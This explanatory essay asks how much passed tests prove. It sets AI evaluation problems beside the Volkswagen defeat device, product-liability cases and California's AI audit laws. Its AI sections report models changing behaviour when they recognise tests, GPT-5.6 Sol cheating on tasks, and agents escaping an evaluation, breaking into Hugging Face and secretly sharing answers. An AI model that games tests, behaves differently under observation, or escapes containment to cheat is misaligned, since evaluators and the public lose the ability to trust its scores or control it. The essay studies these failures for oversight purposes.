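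They also found that developers seldom published results from both before and after safeguards were added. As of July 2025, OpenAI had published both for o1. Anthropic had published only results before safeguards for Claude 3 and 3.5, Google had published only results after safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek had published neither for R1. A regulator comparing Anthropic's figures with Google's would have been comparing models without safeguards to a model with them.

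### The Volkswagen precedent

In all these cases, people change the system between the test and its use. A system can also detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. The best-known example is a car.

American regulators measured exhaust emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars met the limit of 0.07 grams per mile for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. They reported in May 2014 that a Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had met it in the laboratory. A BMW in the same study mostly stayed within the limit on the road, except on a hilly route, so the difference between laboratory and road driving alone could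 not explain Volkswagen's figures.

The explanation was the cars' software, which recognised a test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test and cut them back at other times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014, promising a fix. California's regulator then varied the laboratory test by repeating one part of the driving pattern, and found that emissions kept rising. Regulators refused to approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen explained the results, and in September 2015 the company admitted what it had done.

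The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. About 482,000 of them were in the United States, and Volkswagen said some 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

The EPA accused Volkswagen of two kinds of violation. The first was installing devices that defeat emissions controls, which American law bans whatever the test results. The second was selling cars that its certificates did not cover, because the cars did not match the description in Volkswagen's applications, which had not disclosed the device.

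### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the test, but an AI model can learn to recognize tests during training without anyone planning it. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often the reasoning a model writes before answering refers to a test.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the rate of such reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn said that this model's evaluation awareness seemed to result from training for capability. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as he understood it, the awareness came mostly from alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports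 that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

There is evidence that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn described an experiment in which researchers removed the test-related reasoning from a model's train of thought, and covert misbehaviour increased. Some of the model's good conduct had therefore depended on recognising the test. OpenAI has acknowledged that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

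A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that a model's response to signs of testing can change quickly between versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task on which they could cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The post calls its findings very tentative, and few real tests are labelled so plainly. Still, someone who had found that Fable 5.1 barely responded to such cues would have been wrong to assume the same of Fable 5.2.

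Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that OpenAI relies on. They tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar cases from anonymised Codex records. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

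Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material. A plausible explanation is that a model looking for planted instructions treats a genuine warning as one of them. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

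None of this establishes that a model intended to deceive, whereas Volkswagen's guilty plea settled that people had meant to deceive regulators. A model whose reasoning mentions a test may have correctly recognised one, because many tests contain invented names, implausible coincidences or tools that return inconsistent results. If its behaviour then changes, the change shows that the behaviour depends on the cue, but not why. Fable 5.2 may have cheated less because it took the added line to imply that shortcuts were unwelcome, as a conscientious employee might.

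Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current AIs don't game their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. He also said that it is very hard to make sure that results are informative about settings evaluators haven't tested. Both statements can be true, because a model with no hidden plan can still behave better when it sees signs of a test. Its score will then overstate how well it behaves without those signs. An evaluator can't rule this out by finding no mention of a test in the model's reasoning, since a model may respond to a cue without writing about it.

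### How to count cheating

A model can also undermine a test by getting credit for a task without doing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 while trying to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this at a higher detected rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

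| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure suits someone who wants to know how much sound software the model will produce, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate.

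A threshold of 24 hours, for example, would fall between the first figure and the other two, so whether the model crossed it would depend on the scoring rule. METR instead used scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

METR found the open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI could detect such behaviour and was willing to disclose it. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection. According to METR, traditional testing before release can't distinguish an improved model from an evasive one, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its report before publication, though METR did not change its conclusions as a result.

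### An evaluation that was not isolated

Evaluators make assumptions about the environment as well as the model. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. In its first statement about the evaluation, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". To measure the models' maximum ability, it had switched off the safeguards that its products use.

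The isolation failed, and the models reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find material that would help them pass the evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages and share their discoveries. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

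The incident undermines the scores as well as the security of the evaluation. OpenAI had planned to test agents working alone and offline, but some of them were working as a group with internet access. Most of the agents involved had got a correct answer by cheating. Anyone who took their scores to show what a single isolated agent can do would be wrong about the test conditions, and could not tell from the scores.

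The model mainly responsible for the incident was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and it ran with reduced safeguards, so the incident was not a test of OpenAI's products. The incident is strong evidence of what such models can do when controls fail, but weak evidence of how often a released model with its safeguards on would do the same.

### Remedies and their gaps

The most direct remedy is to test the configuration that people will use. The bank in the opening example can test its own assistant with its instructions, records and filters in place. That covers ordinary use, but not what an attacker could do after removing the filters. A model developer can't test every configuration, because its customers build thousands of different systems on the same model.

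Repeating the tests after each change deals with updates, provided someone correctly decides which changes require new tests. A rule that required them only for a new version of the model would have missed the difference between Astra's two scores, because that difference came from the harness. A customer may not know that the developer has changed something. If a model recognises a test, running the same test again will repeat the error. California's regulator made progress with Volkswagen by changing the test.

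Monitoring in use covers the real configuration and the real users, including ones that nobody predicted. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents it as one of three methods, alongside fixed tests and audits in which other AI systems search for failures. But monitoring usually detects a problem only after it has begun, and someone then has to interpret the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious agent activity on 27 June. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, and the agents broke into Hugging Face about two weeks later. Developers of models that anyone can download can't monitor copies running on other people's computers.

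Audits can find failures that ordinary use has not yet exposed. According to Infobae, OpenAI's audits found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and fabricating records without telling the user. Such an audit shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. If an audit finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was.

Random checks give a better idea of how common a problem is. After the Volkswagen affair, the European Union added road tests to its approval process for new cars, so a good laboratory result was no longer enough. Developers can do something similar before release by replaying a sample of real conversations with the new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often in such replays as in real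 use, whereas the rate in traditional tests differed from that in real use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also compares the replays with two other ways of estimating how often a model will misbehave, for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by more than half. The replays gave a better estimate than the previous model's record in 8 of 11 cases, and a better one than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in 4 of 4. These samples are small, and if the replays and the previous model's record were equally accurate, the replays would still give the better estimate in at least 8 of 11 cases about 11% of the time.

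Replaying last month's conversations can't show what new users will ask next month. If the conversations involve tools, the evaluator also has to simulate the tools' responses, and Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal to the model that it is being tested. Random samples can also miss rare failures. Even 300 replays without a problem are still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%.

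Outside evaluators have begun to get some of the internal access that METR considers necessary. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff will work at OpenAI and study how well the company's own tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to game the scoring. The project could show whether passing those tests predicts how the models behave elsewhere. It won't cover the instructions and tools that OpenAI's customers add, so a bank that builds an assistant on one of the models would still have to test that assistant.

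## What legal effect courts and statutes give to a passed test

A legislature can give a passed test more or less legal weight than the evidence behind it justifies. In 1995 Michigan protected drug makers from almost all injury claims over drugs approved by the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The state repealed the protection in 2023. The repeal changed whether an injured patient could sue, but not how strongly FDA approval indicates that a drug is safe.

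The legal effect of a pass usually falls into one of four grades, listed here from strongest to weakest:

1. The pass bars the claim. The court has to dismiss it, even if the claimant has good evidence that the product was dangerous.
2. The pass creates a rebuttable presumption. The court treats the product as acceptable unless the claimant proves otherwise.
3. The pass is evidence only. The judge or jury weighs it with everything else.
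4. The pass has no bearing on the dispute, because the test concerned a different question.

The grade belongs to the pass in a particular dispute, so one certificate can bar one claim and have no bearing on another.

### Two routes to market for medical devices

The US Supreme Court addressed both ends of this scale in two cases involving the manufacturer Medtronic. Under a 1976 law, a new device in the highest risk class, such as a pacemaker, normally needs premarket approval from the FDA. But a manufacturer can avoid this by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one. This shorter route is called 510(k) clearance, after a section of the law.

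In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), Justice Stevens wrote that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for premarket approval and 20 hours on each 510(k) review. These averages come from congressional hearings in 1987 and don't show how long the agency spent on any particular device.

Both cases depended on a clause that stops states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Lawyers call this pre-emption. Medtronic argued that an injury claim under state law imposes such a requirement, because having to pay damages for a design pressures a company to change it.

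In 1982, the FDA cleared Medtronic's pacemaker lead, the part that carries the signal to the heart. Lora Lohr received one in 1987. Three years later her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. Medtronic argued that the clearance amounted to a federal requirement about the lead's design, which Florida's courts could not second-guess.

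The justices rejected the argument. The FDA had compared the lead with older devices, and if those were dangerous, an equivalent lead could be dangerous too. The agency had not required the lead to take any particular form, so a Florida court had no federal design requirement to contradict. The FDA had also warned Medtronic in its letter that presenting the clearance as official approval would be misleading.

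Lohr's claim could therefore continue, and the clearance had almost no bearing on whether the design was safe. American courts have since disagreed about whether jurors should hear about 510(k) clearance. In *Cisson v. C. R. Bard* (2016), a case about surgical mesh, a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude evidence of the clearance, partly because it showed little about safety.

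*Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a balloon catheter, which doctors inflate inside a narrowed artery to widen it. The FDA had approved the catheter in 1994 through the longer route, premarket approval. In 1996 one burst inside Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The label warned against using it in arteries like his, and his doctor had inflated it to ten atmospheres, above the limit of eight. Riegel and his wife claimed that the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture violated New York law.

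In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 barred the Riegels' claims over a Medtronic catheter. Justice Scalia reasoned that the FDA grants premarket approval only after it examines the device's studies, components, manufacturing methods and label, and finds a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The manufacturer must then make the device almost exactly as the application describes, and needs permission for any change that would affect safety. A jury that demanded a safer catheter would be adding to these federal requirements, which the law does not let states do. The ruling did not rest on the doctor's misuse of the catheter, and the justices did not decide whether it was defective.

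Premarket approval bars claims because the FDA has judged the safety of that device and tied the manufacturer to the approved design. The FDA does neither in a 510(k) review. The depth of the review mattered because of those decisions, and no particular number of hours triggers the bar.

Even a thorough regulatory review bars injury claims only if the law gives it that effect. The FDA examines new drugs closely, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court upheld damages for a woman who lost part of her arm after being injected with a drug whose label the agency had approved. Congress had not enacted a clause for prescription drugs like the one that bars some state-law claims over medical devices.

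The bar in *Riegel* still lets states allow patients to recover damages for injuries that result from a breach of the federal requirements, for example if a manufacturer departs from the approved design. The Riegels made this argument too late for the Court to consider it. The bar also covers few products. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices under section 510(k) and gave premarket approval to 32, about 1% of the total.

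### Evidence of reasonable care

Passing most tests has a weaker legal effect than premarket approval. In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. Under section 288C of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a defendant who complied with a statute or regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions. According to the official comment on the section, which the Supreme Court of California quoted in *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc.* (1993), such rules are normally minimum standards for ordinary situations.

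Violating a safety statute has a stronger legal effect than complying with it, just as failing an MOT shows more than passing one. In California, proof that a defendant violated a safety statute raises a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut only with a justification or excuse. Compliance doesn't normally raise a presumption that the defendant wasn't negligent.

The California Court of Appeal's *Howard v. Omni Hotels Management Corporation* (2012) shows how a court weighs a passed test as evidence. Howard slipped in a hotel bathtub and sued the tub's manufacturer, Kohler. Industry standards required the non-slip surface to have a coefficient of friction of at least 0.04. Kohler's engineer tested nine areas of the tub. All nine met the minimum, and their average was 0.16, four times the required value. Howard's expert accepted that the tub met the standards but said they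 should be higher.

The judges said meeting industry standards would not have been enough to win by itself. Kohler won because it also had evidence that it checked five tubs a week at its factory and investigated complaints, and because Howard's expert had little except his own opinion to support a higher standard. The result could have been different if Kohler had known of a danger the standards did not address.

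Sometimes compliance decides the case even though no statute makes it a defence. In *Ramirez*, a mother gave her baby son aspirin for cold symptoms. He developed Reye's syndrome, a rare disease that researchers had linked to aspirin, and suffered severe brain damage. The package had a warning about the disease in English, but she read only Spanish. The family's lawyers argued that the manufacturer should have warned her in Spanish too.

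The judges ruled that the manufacturer was not liable for omitting a Spanish warning, because federal and state law required warnings only in English. They thought legislators and regulators could better decide when companies should use other languages, and California's legislature had already made such decisions for many public documents and services. The parties agreed that people in the United States speak more than 148 languages. If juries could decide case by case, a manufacturer would have to guess which of those languages to print.

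The comment on section 288C allows this result, since a court may accept the legal minimum as sufficient when the case involves only the ordinary situation lawmakers had in mind. A consumer who can't read English is foreseeable, and the FDA had considered labels in other languages and encouraged them without requiring them. In *Howard*, by contrast, the standards came from trade associations, and no legislature or regulator had decided that 0.04 was enough.

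Companies sometimes defend themselves by pointing out that they did what their competitors did. The best-known answer to this argument is the Second Circuit's decision in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York passed a sheltered anchorage in Delaware, met a gale off New Jersey, and lost two barges. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast that would have persuaded careful masters to take shelter, but the masters' personal radios, the only ones on the tugs, were not working.

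Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, held that the tugs should have had working radio receivers. He accepted that reasonable care is usually what people in a trade commonly do, but said that an entire trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device. The result did not depend on this now-famous remark, because he also found that the trade had no settled custom about radios. One company equipped its tugs with them, and others left it to the crew.

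In the same case, a federal statute on ships' radio transmitters, which crews used to call for help, had no bearing on the dispute. Hand dismissed it in two sentences because the tugs had needed receivers to hear the forecast. Even a transmitter certificate issued the day before a tug sailed would have been no evidence that its master could receive a weather report.

### Presumptions and their limits

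A statute can give a pass an intermediate effect by creating a presumption that the claimant can rebut. Under section 82.008 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code, a manufacturer is presumed not liable for a product's design, formula or labelling if it complied with a mandatory federal safety standard that governed the risk that allegedly caused the harm. The claimant can rebut the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public from unreasonable risks, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information.

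How much a presumption helps a manufacturer depends on what the claimant has to prove to overcome it. *Ramirez* cites the Model Uniform Product Liability Act, a template for state legislation, which presumes that a warning was adequate if it met official standards. A claimant can overcome that presumption by proving that a reasonably prudent seller would have taken additional precautions. But a claimant in a negligence case already has to prove something very similar, so the presumption may give the manufacturer little extra protection. To overcome the presumption in Texas, the claimant has to show that the federal standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer misled the government, which is usually much harder.

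The presumption also applies only if the standard governed the risk that allegedly caused the harm. In *Kia Motors Corp. v. Ruiz* (2014), a driver died in a head-on collision in which her airbag did not inflate. Kia relied on the car's compliance with a federal standard that requires manufacturers to crash cars and measure the forces on dummies inside. The claimants blamed a faulty connection in the airbag's wiring. The Texas Supreme Court held that the presumption didn't apply, because the crash standard did not govern the risk that a wiring fault would stop the airbag from working. The court ordered a new trial for a different reason, so its ruling on the presumption did not settle whether Kia was liable.

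The European Union uses a similar idea to decide whether products can be sold. EU law sets general safety requirements for products such as toys, machinery and medical devices. The European Commission asks a standards organisation to work out the technical details, then publishes a reference to the resulting standard in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets this harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, but only with the legal requirements the standard covers.

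For toys, one harmonised standard, EN 71-1, covers mechanical hazards, including small parts that could choke a child. Another, EN 71-3, covers lead and other harmful elements that could come out of the paint. A wooden train that conforms to EN 71-1 is presumed to meet the legal requirements on choking hazards, but not those on lead. The manufacturer needs separate evidence that the paint is safe. Because harmonised standards are normally voluntary, the manufacturer can follow EN 71-3 or show in some other way that the train meets the law.

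The presumption makes it easier to sell a conforming toy across the EU, but authorities can still remove the toy from the market if they find that it is dangerous, and an injured person can still claim compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that enter the market after 9 December 2026, gives a failure more legal effect than a pass, as California law does. Courts will presume that a product is defective if it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, but they will not presume that a product that met those requirements was free of defects.

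### What the certifier checked at PIP

For some products, EU law also requires an outside organisation, called a notified body, to assess the manufacturer. Many notified bodies are private companies that manufacturers hire. The scandal over breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) raised the question of how thoroughly a notified body must investigate a manufacturer.

PIP's implants had a CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. According to The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, the mark was for implants with medical silicone, but for years PIP sold implants containing industrial silicone. A French court convicted the founder and several managers of fraud. Because patients received different products from the ones PIP had submitted for assessment, the mark was no evidence that the implants they received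 were safe.

PIP went bankrupt, so patients looked for someone else to sue. PIP's notified body was the German company TÜV Rheinland, which had examined the implants' design and audited PIP's quality system. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing each visit in advance. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that TÜV would have discovered that PIP was not using an approved silicone if it had inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

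The German court hearing her case asked the EU's highest court what the rules on medical devices required. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), a press release, summarises the answer. A notified body had no general duty to do any of the three things that might have exposed the fraud:

- make unannounced inspections
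- examine the devices themselves
- examine the manufacturer's business records

The certifying body's duties expanded if it had evidence that a device might not comply. It then had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations, including making sure that the manufacturer followed the approved quality system and deciding whether the certificate could remain in force.

A certifier that never checks invoices or tests the product is unlikely to find the evidence that would require it to investigate further. TÜV could reasonably reply that an audit of a quality system is not a fraud investigation, and that a manufacturer set on deceiving its auditors can also falsify invoices. But patients had no practical way to check the silicone, so a certificate that depended on the manufacturer's honesty gave them little protection against fraud.

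The judges also said that a notified body's work was meant to protect the people who use the devices, but this did not automatically give those people a right to compensation. *Defective medical devices* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) explains that the ruling left national courts to decide whether a notified body is directly liable to patients. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In 2021, in a case brought by other patients, a Paris appeal court found that TÜV had been negligent.

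The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has since required notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of the manufacturers' products. A certificate under the new rules is better evidence about the products on sale than one under the old rules, though a manufacturer could still change a material between visits.

### How much effect a pass should have

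The main argument for giving a pass strong legal effect is that companies need to know in advance what the law requires. A manufacturer can read a regulation before it prints a label or designs a catheter, but it can't know how a jury will decide after an accident. The problem is worse for a company that sells across the United States, because each state has its own injury law. The judges in *Ramirez* gave uniformity and predictability as reasons for following the statutory rule.

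Giving a passed test strong legal effect can also encourage testing. Premarket approval takes much more work than 510(k) clearance, and one benefit manufacturers get in return is protection from lawsuits. If a pass counted only as evidence, some companies would test less, especially if claimants could use the results against them. But the protection has to depend on the quality of the test. If 510(k) clearance gave the same protection as premarket approval, few manufacturers would choose the longer process when they had a choice.

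In *Riegel*, Scalia relied on the FDA's expertise in weighing a device's risks against its benefits for all patients, while jurors see one person the device injured and don't hear from the patients it helped. He mentioned a children's heart pump that the FDA had approved even though fewer than half of the patients who used it survived. A jury considering one death might call the pump unacceptably dangerous, but children with failing hearts may have no better option.

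Those who favour a weaker effect reply that a pass often shows only that a product met a minimum. Standards also go out of date. A regulator decides on the evidence available at the time, and a risk may become apparent only after thousands of people have used the product. American device manufacturers have to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, which can withdraw its approval to protect future patients, but withdrawal doesn't compensate those already injured.

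Regulators also depend on information from the manufacturer. A company may know of complaints, internal test results or production shortcuts that never reached the agency, and a jury might learn about them because claimants' lawyers can demand internal documents before trial. If courts must dismiss claims at the start, lawyers can't use this process to find out what the regulator missed. The Texas statute lets a claimant rebut the presumption by proving that the manufacturer withheld relevant information, but the claimant must first find the evidence.

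Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter in *Riegel*, doubted that Congress had meant to remove injured patients' existing remedy without saying so. Congress had passed the 1976 law after defective devices, including a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield, injured many people, and it had created no federal scheme to compensate them. Scalia answered that the text of the clause did remove the remedy. Justice Stevens agreed with him about the text but said that balancing injured patients against people waiting for new devices was the Court's own policy argument, not Congress's.

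The FDA's view of how much legal effect its approval should have was also not consistent. In 1997 its former chief counsel wrote that even thorough regulation could miss problems with a device, and that lawsuits gave consumers separate protection. By 2008 the FDA supported Medtronic. Its knowledge of medical devices is a good reason to respect its judgment about a catheter, but a weaker reason to follow its view on who should pay when a catheter bursts.

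The case for giving a passed test strong legal effect is best when the regulator examined the same risk that injured the claimant and had the same information as the manufacturer. A jury that decides the question again is then likely to add cost and uncertainty without learning much. If the regulator never considered the risk, barring the claim protects the manufacturer even though nobody has assessed that risk. The Texas presumption follows this distinction, but this makes outcomes somewhat less predictable. *Ruiz* reached the state's highest court partly because of a dispute over which risks a crash test covers.

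Legislators can also separate compensation from blame. In 1986, Congress created a fund to pay people injured by childhood vaccines and financed it with a tax on each dose. Recipients don't have to prove that the vaccine was defective, and the same law bars claims that the manufacturer should have designed it differently.

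## What AI laws say a passed evaluation or audit proves

In March 2025, California's SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, offered developers a complete defence to most injury claims over AI systems with outside certification. Under the version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a claim. On the four-grade scale of legal effect, the bill went from nearly barring the claim to treating the audit as evidence only.

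### How the defence disappeared

Under the original version of California's SB 813, the attorney general would have chosen private certifiers after reviewing their plans for checking AI systems. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the defendant would have had an affirmative defence, except in cases of intentional misconduct. An affirmative defence defeats a claim even when the claimant proves every element of it. The law firm Pillsbury called this protection a "certification shield".

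The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the software's developer.

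Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself. It told the committee's staff that probably only a handful of organisations, including Fathom, had the necessary expertise. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought AI was changing too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate. They argued that independent experts could keep the standards up to date and that the bill would give developers a reason to meet them.

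The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, replied that a developer that met good standards could already argue in court that it had been careful, and a jury could decide whether the standards were good enough. They said the defence would leave injured people with nothing if the certifier's standards were poor. A coalition of advocacy groups added that the defence would apply even if the attorney general had already begun to remove the certifier's designation, as long as the system was still certified when the injury happened.

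The committee's staff also worried about incentives. Because only intentional misconduct could defeat the defence, a company using a certified system would be safer in court if it didn't look for dangers. Certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards. Industry groups also opposed the bill, even though their members stood to gain from the shield. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" had no clear meaning, and TechNet, a trade association, wanted the state to use established standards bodies instead.

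After these objections, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. Companies that only used the system lost their protection. Plural Policy's *SB 813* (2025) records the amendment on 1 May 2025.

The presumption was weak, for much the same reason as the one in the Model Uniform Product Liability Act. A claimant could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found to contradict it, and anyone suing for negligence needs such evidence anyway.

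The Senate's appropriations committee held the bill back on 23 May 2025, when it still contained the presumption. The presumption was gone by 16 June 2026, when McNerney amended the bill again. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), prepared for a hearing on 1 July, gives no reason for the removal. The 2025 objections probably contributed, and a change in the bill's design may have too. The new version had auditors assess systems against published standards, so there was no longer a safety certificate for a presumption to attach to.

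At the July hearing, McNerney agreed to add the "not conclusive" clause, one of several amendments made in response to comments from interested groups. On 24 August he narrowed the bill further. In its letter *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association that still opposed the bill, welcomes the removal of a proposed state commission. The commission would have written two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a stricter one for advanced safety.

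### What an audit under SB 813 shows

The enacted text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a developer or user needs to comply with state law. The June version also included audits of whether the AI system itself complied. Under the final text, an auditor might check that a developer has a working procedure for reporting serious incidents but not test how its model behaves.

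Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to suggest drug doses, and a patient receives a large overdose. The developer produces an audit showing that its incident reporting worked well. The audit is some evidence that the company was careful, but the patient's claim depends on whether the developer properly tested the doses the model suggests, which the auditor did not examine. A judge could let the jury see the audit, and the jury could reasonably give it little weight.

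The clause refers to "the fact that an audit has been performed" and doesn't mention the result. An unfavourable audit could therefore also be relevant, for example as evidence that the developer knew about a weakness and did nothing. Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

On either reading, the clause changes California law very little. The court in *Howard v. Omni Hotels* had already treated a manufacturer's compliance with industry standards as evidence that would not have been enough on its own to win the case. The clause gives developers roughly what the Consumer Attorneys had said developers already had.

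The clause also applies only if the auditor followed "a standard identified under this chapter", so no audit can meet this condition until the state identifies a standard. The state's Government Operations Agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, but the Business Software Alliance pointed out that the bill doesn't specify who makes the final decision or how a court should choose the standard that applies to a particular harm.

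The law also rules out liability "solely" for failing to comply with a standard, so a claimant can still use that failure alongside other evidence. The Business Software Alliance wanted legislators to prevent claimants from using the absence of an audit to establish negligence. It argued that companies would otherwise feel they had to pay for audits in case someone sued them, even though the law expressly makes audits voluntary.

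Legislators did not add that protection. A claimant can't argue that SB 813 required an audit, but could argue that a careful developer would have commissioned one. Judge Learned Hand reasoned similarly about the tugs' radios in *The T.J. Hooper*.

The state also does not endorse any AI system. It will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks, but the designation does not cover the systems they examine. The agency must say prominently on its website that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any system. The disclaimer is useful because customers who see that the state has designated an auditor may assume it has approved the product too.

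An IVO can accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor may still want to be hired again. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

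### Auditors have to state their limits

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a public registry of AI auditors, and from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may offer or conduct covered audits in California. Auditors can't review their own earlier work, and can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the same company within the previous 12 months.

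According to Mondaq, each audit report must state the audit's scope, results and limitations, the remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. In the hospital example, the report should make clear that the auditor examined incident reporting and did not test doses. The patient's lawyer could then use the report, which the developer submitted as evidence, to show that the audit does not prove the doses were safe.

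The duty depends on auditors knowing what they missed and describing it usefully. An auditor can easily write that the audit did not cover every risk, but that is true of all audits, so a court learns nothing from it. A statement such as "We did not test the model's answers about children's doses" is far more useful, but an auditor can write it only if they thought of children's doses.

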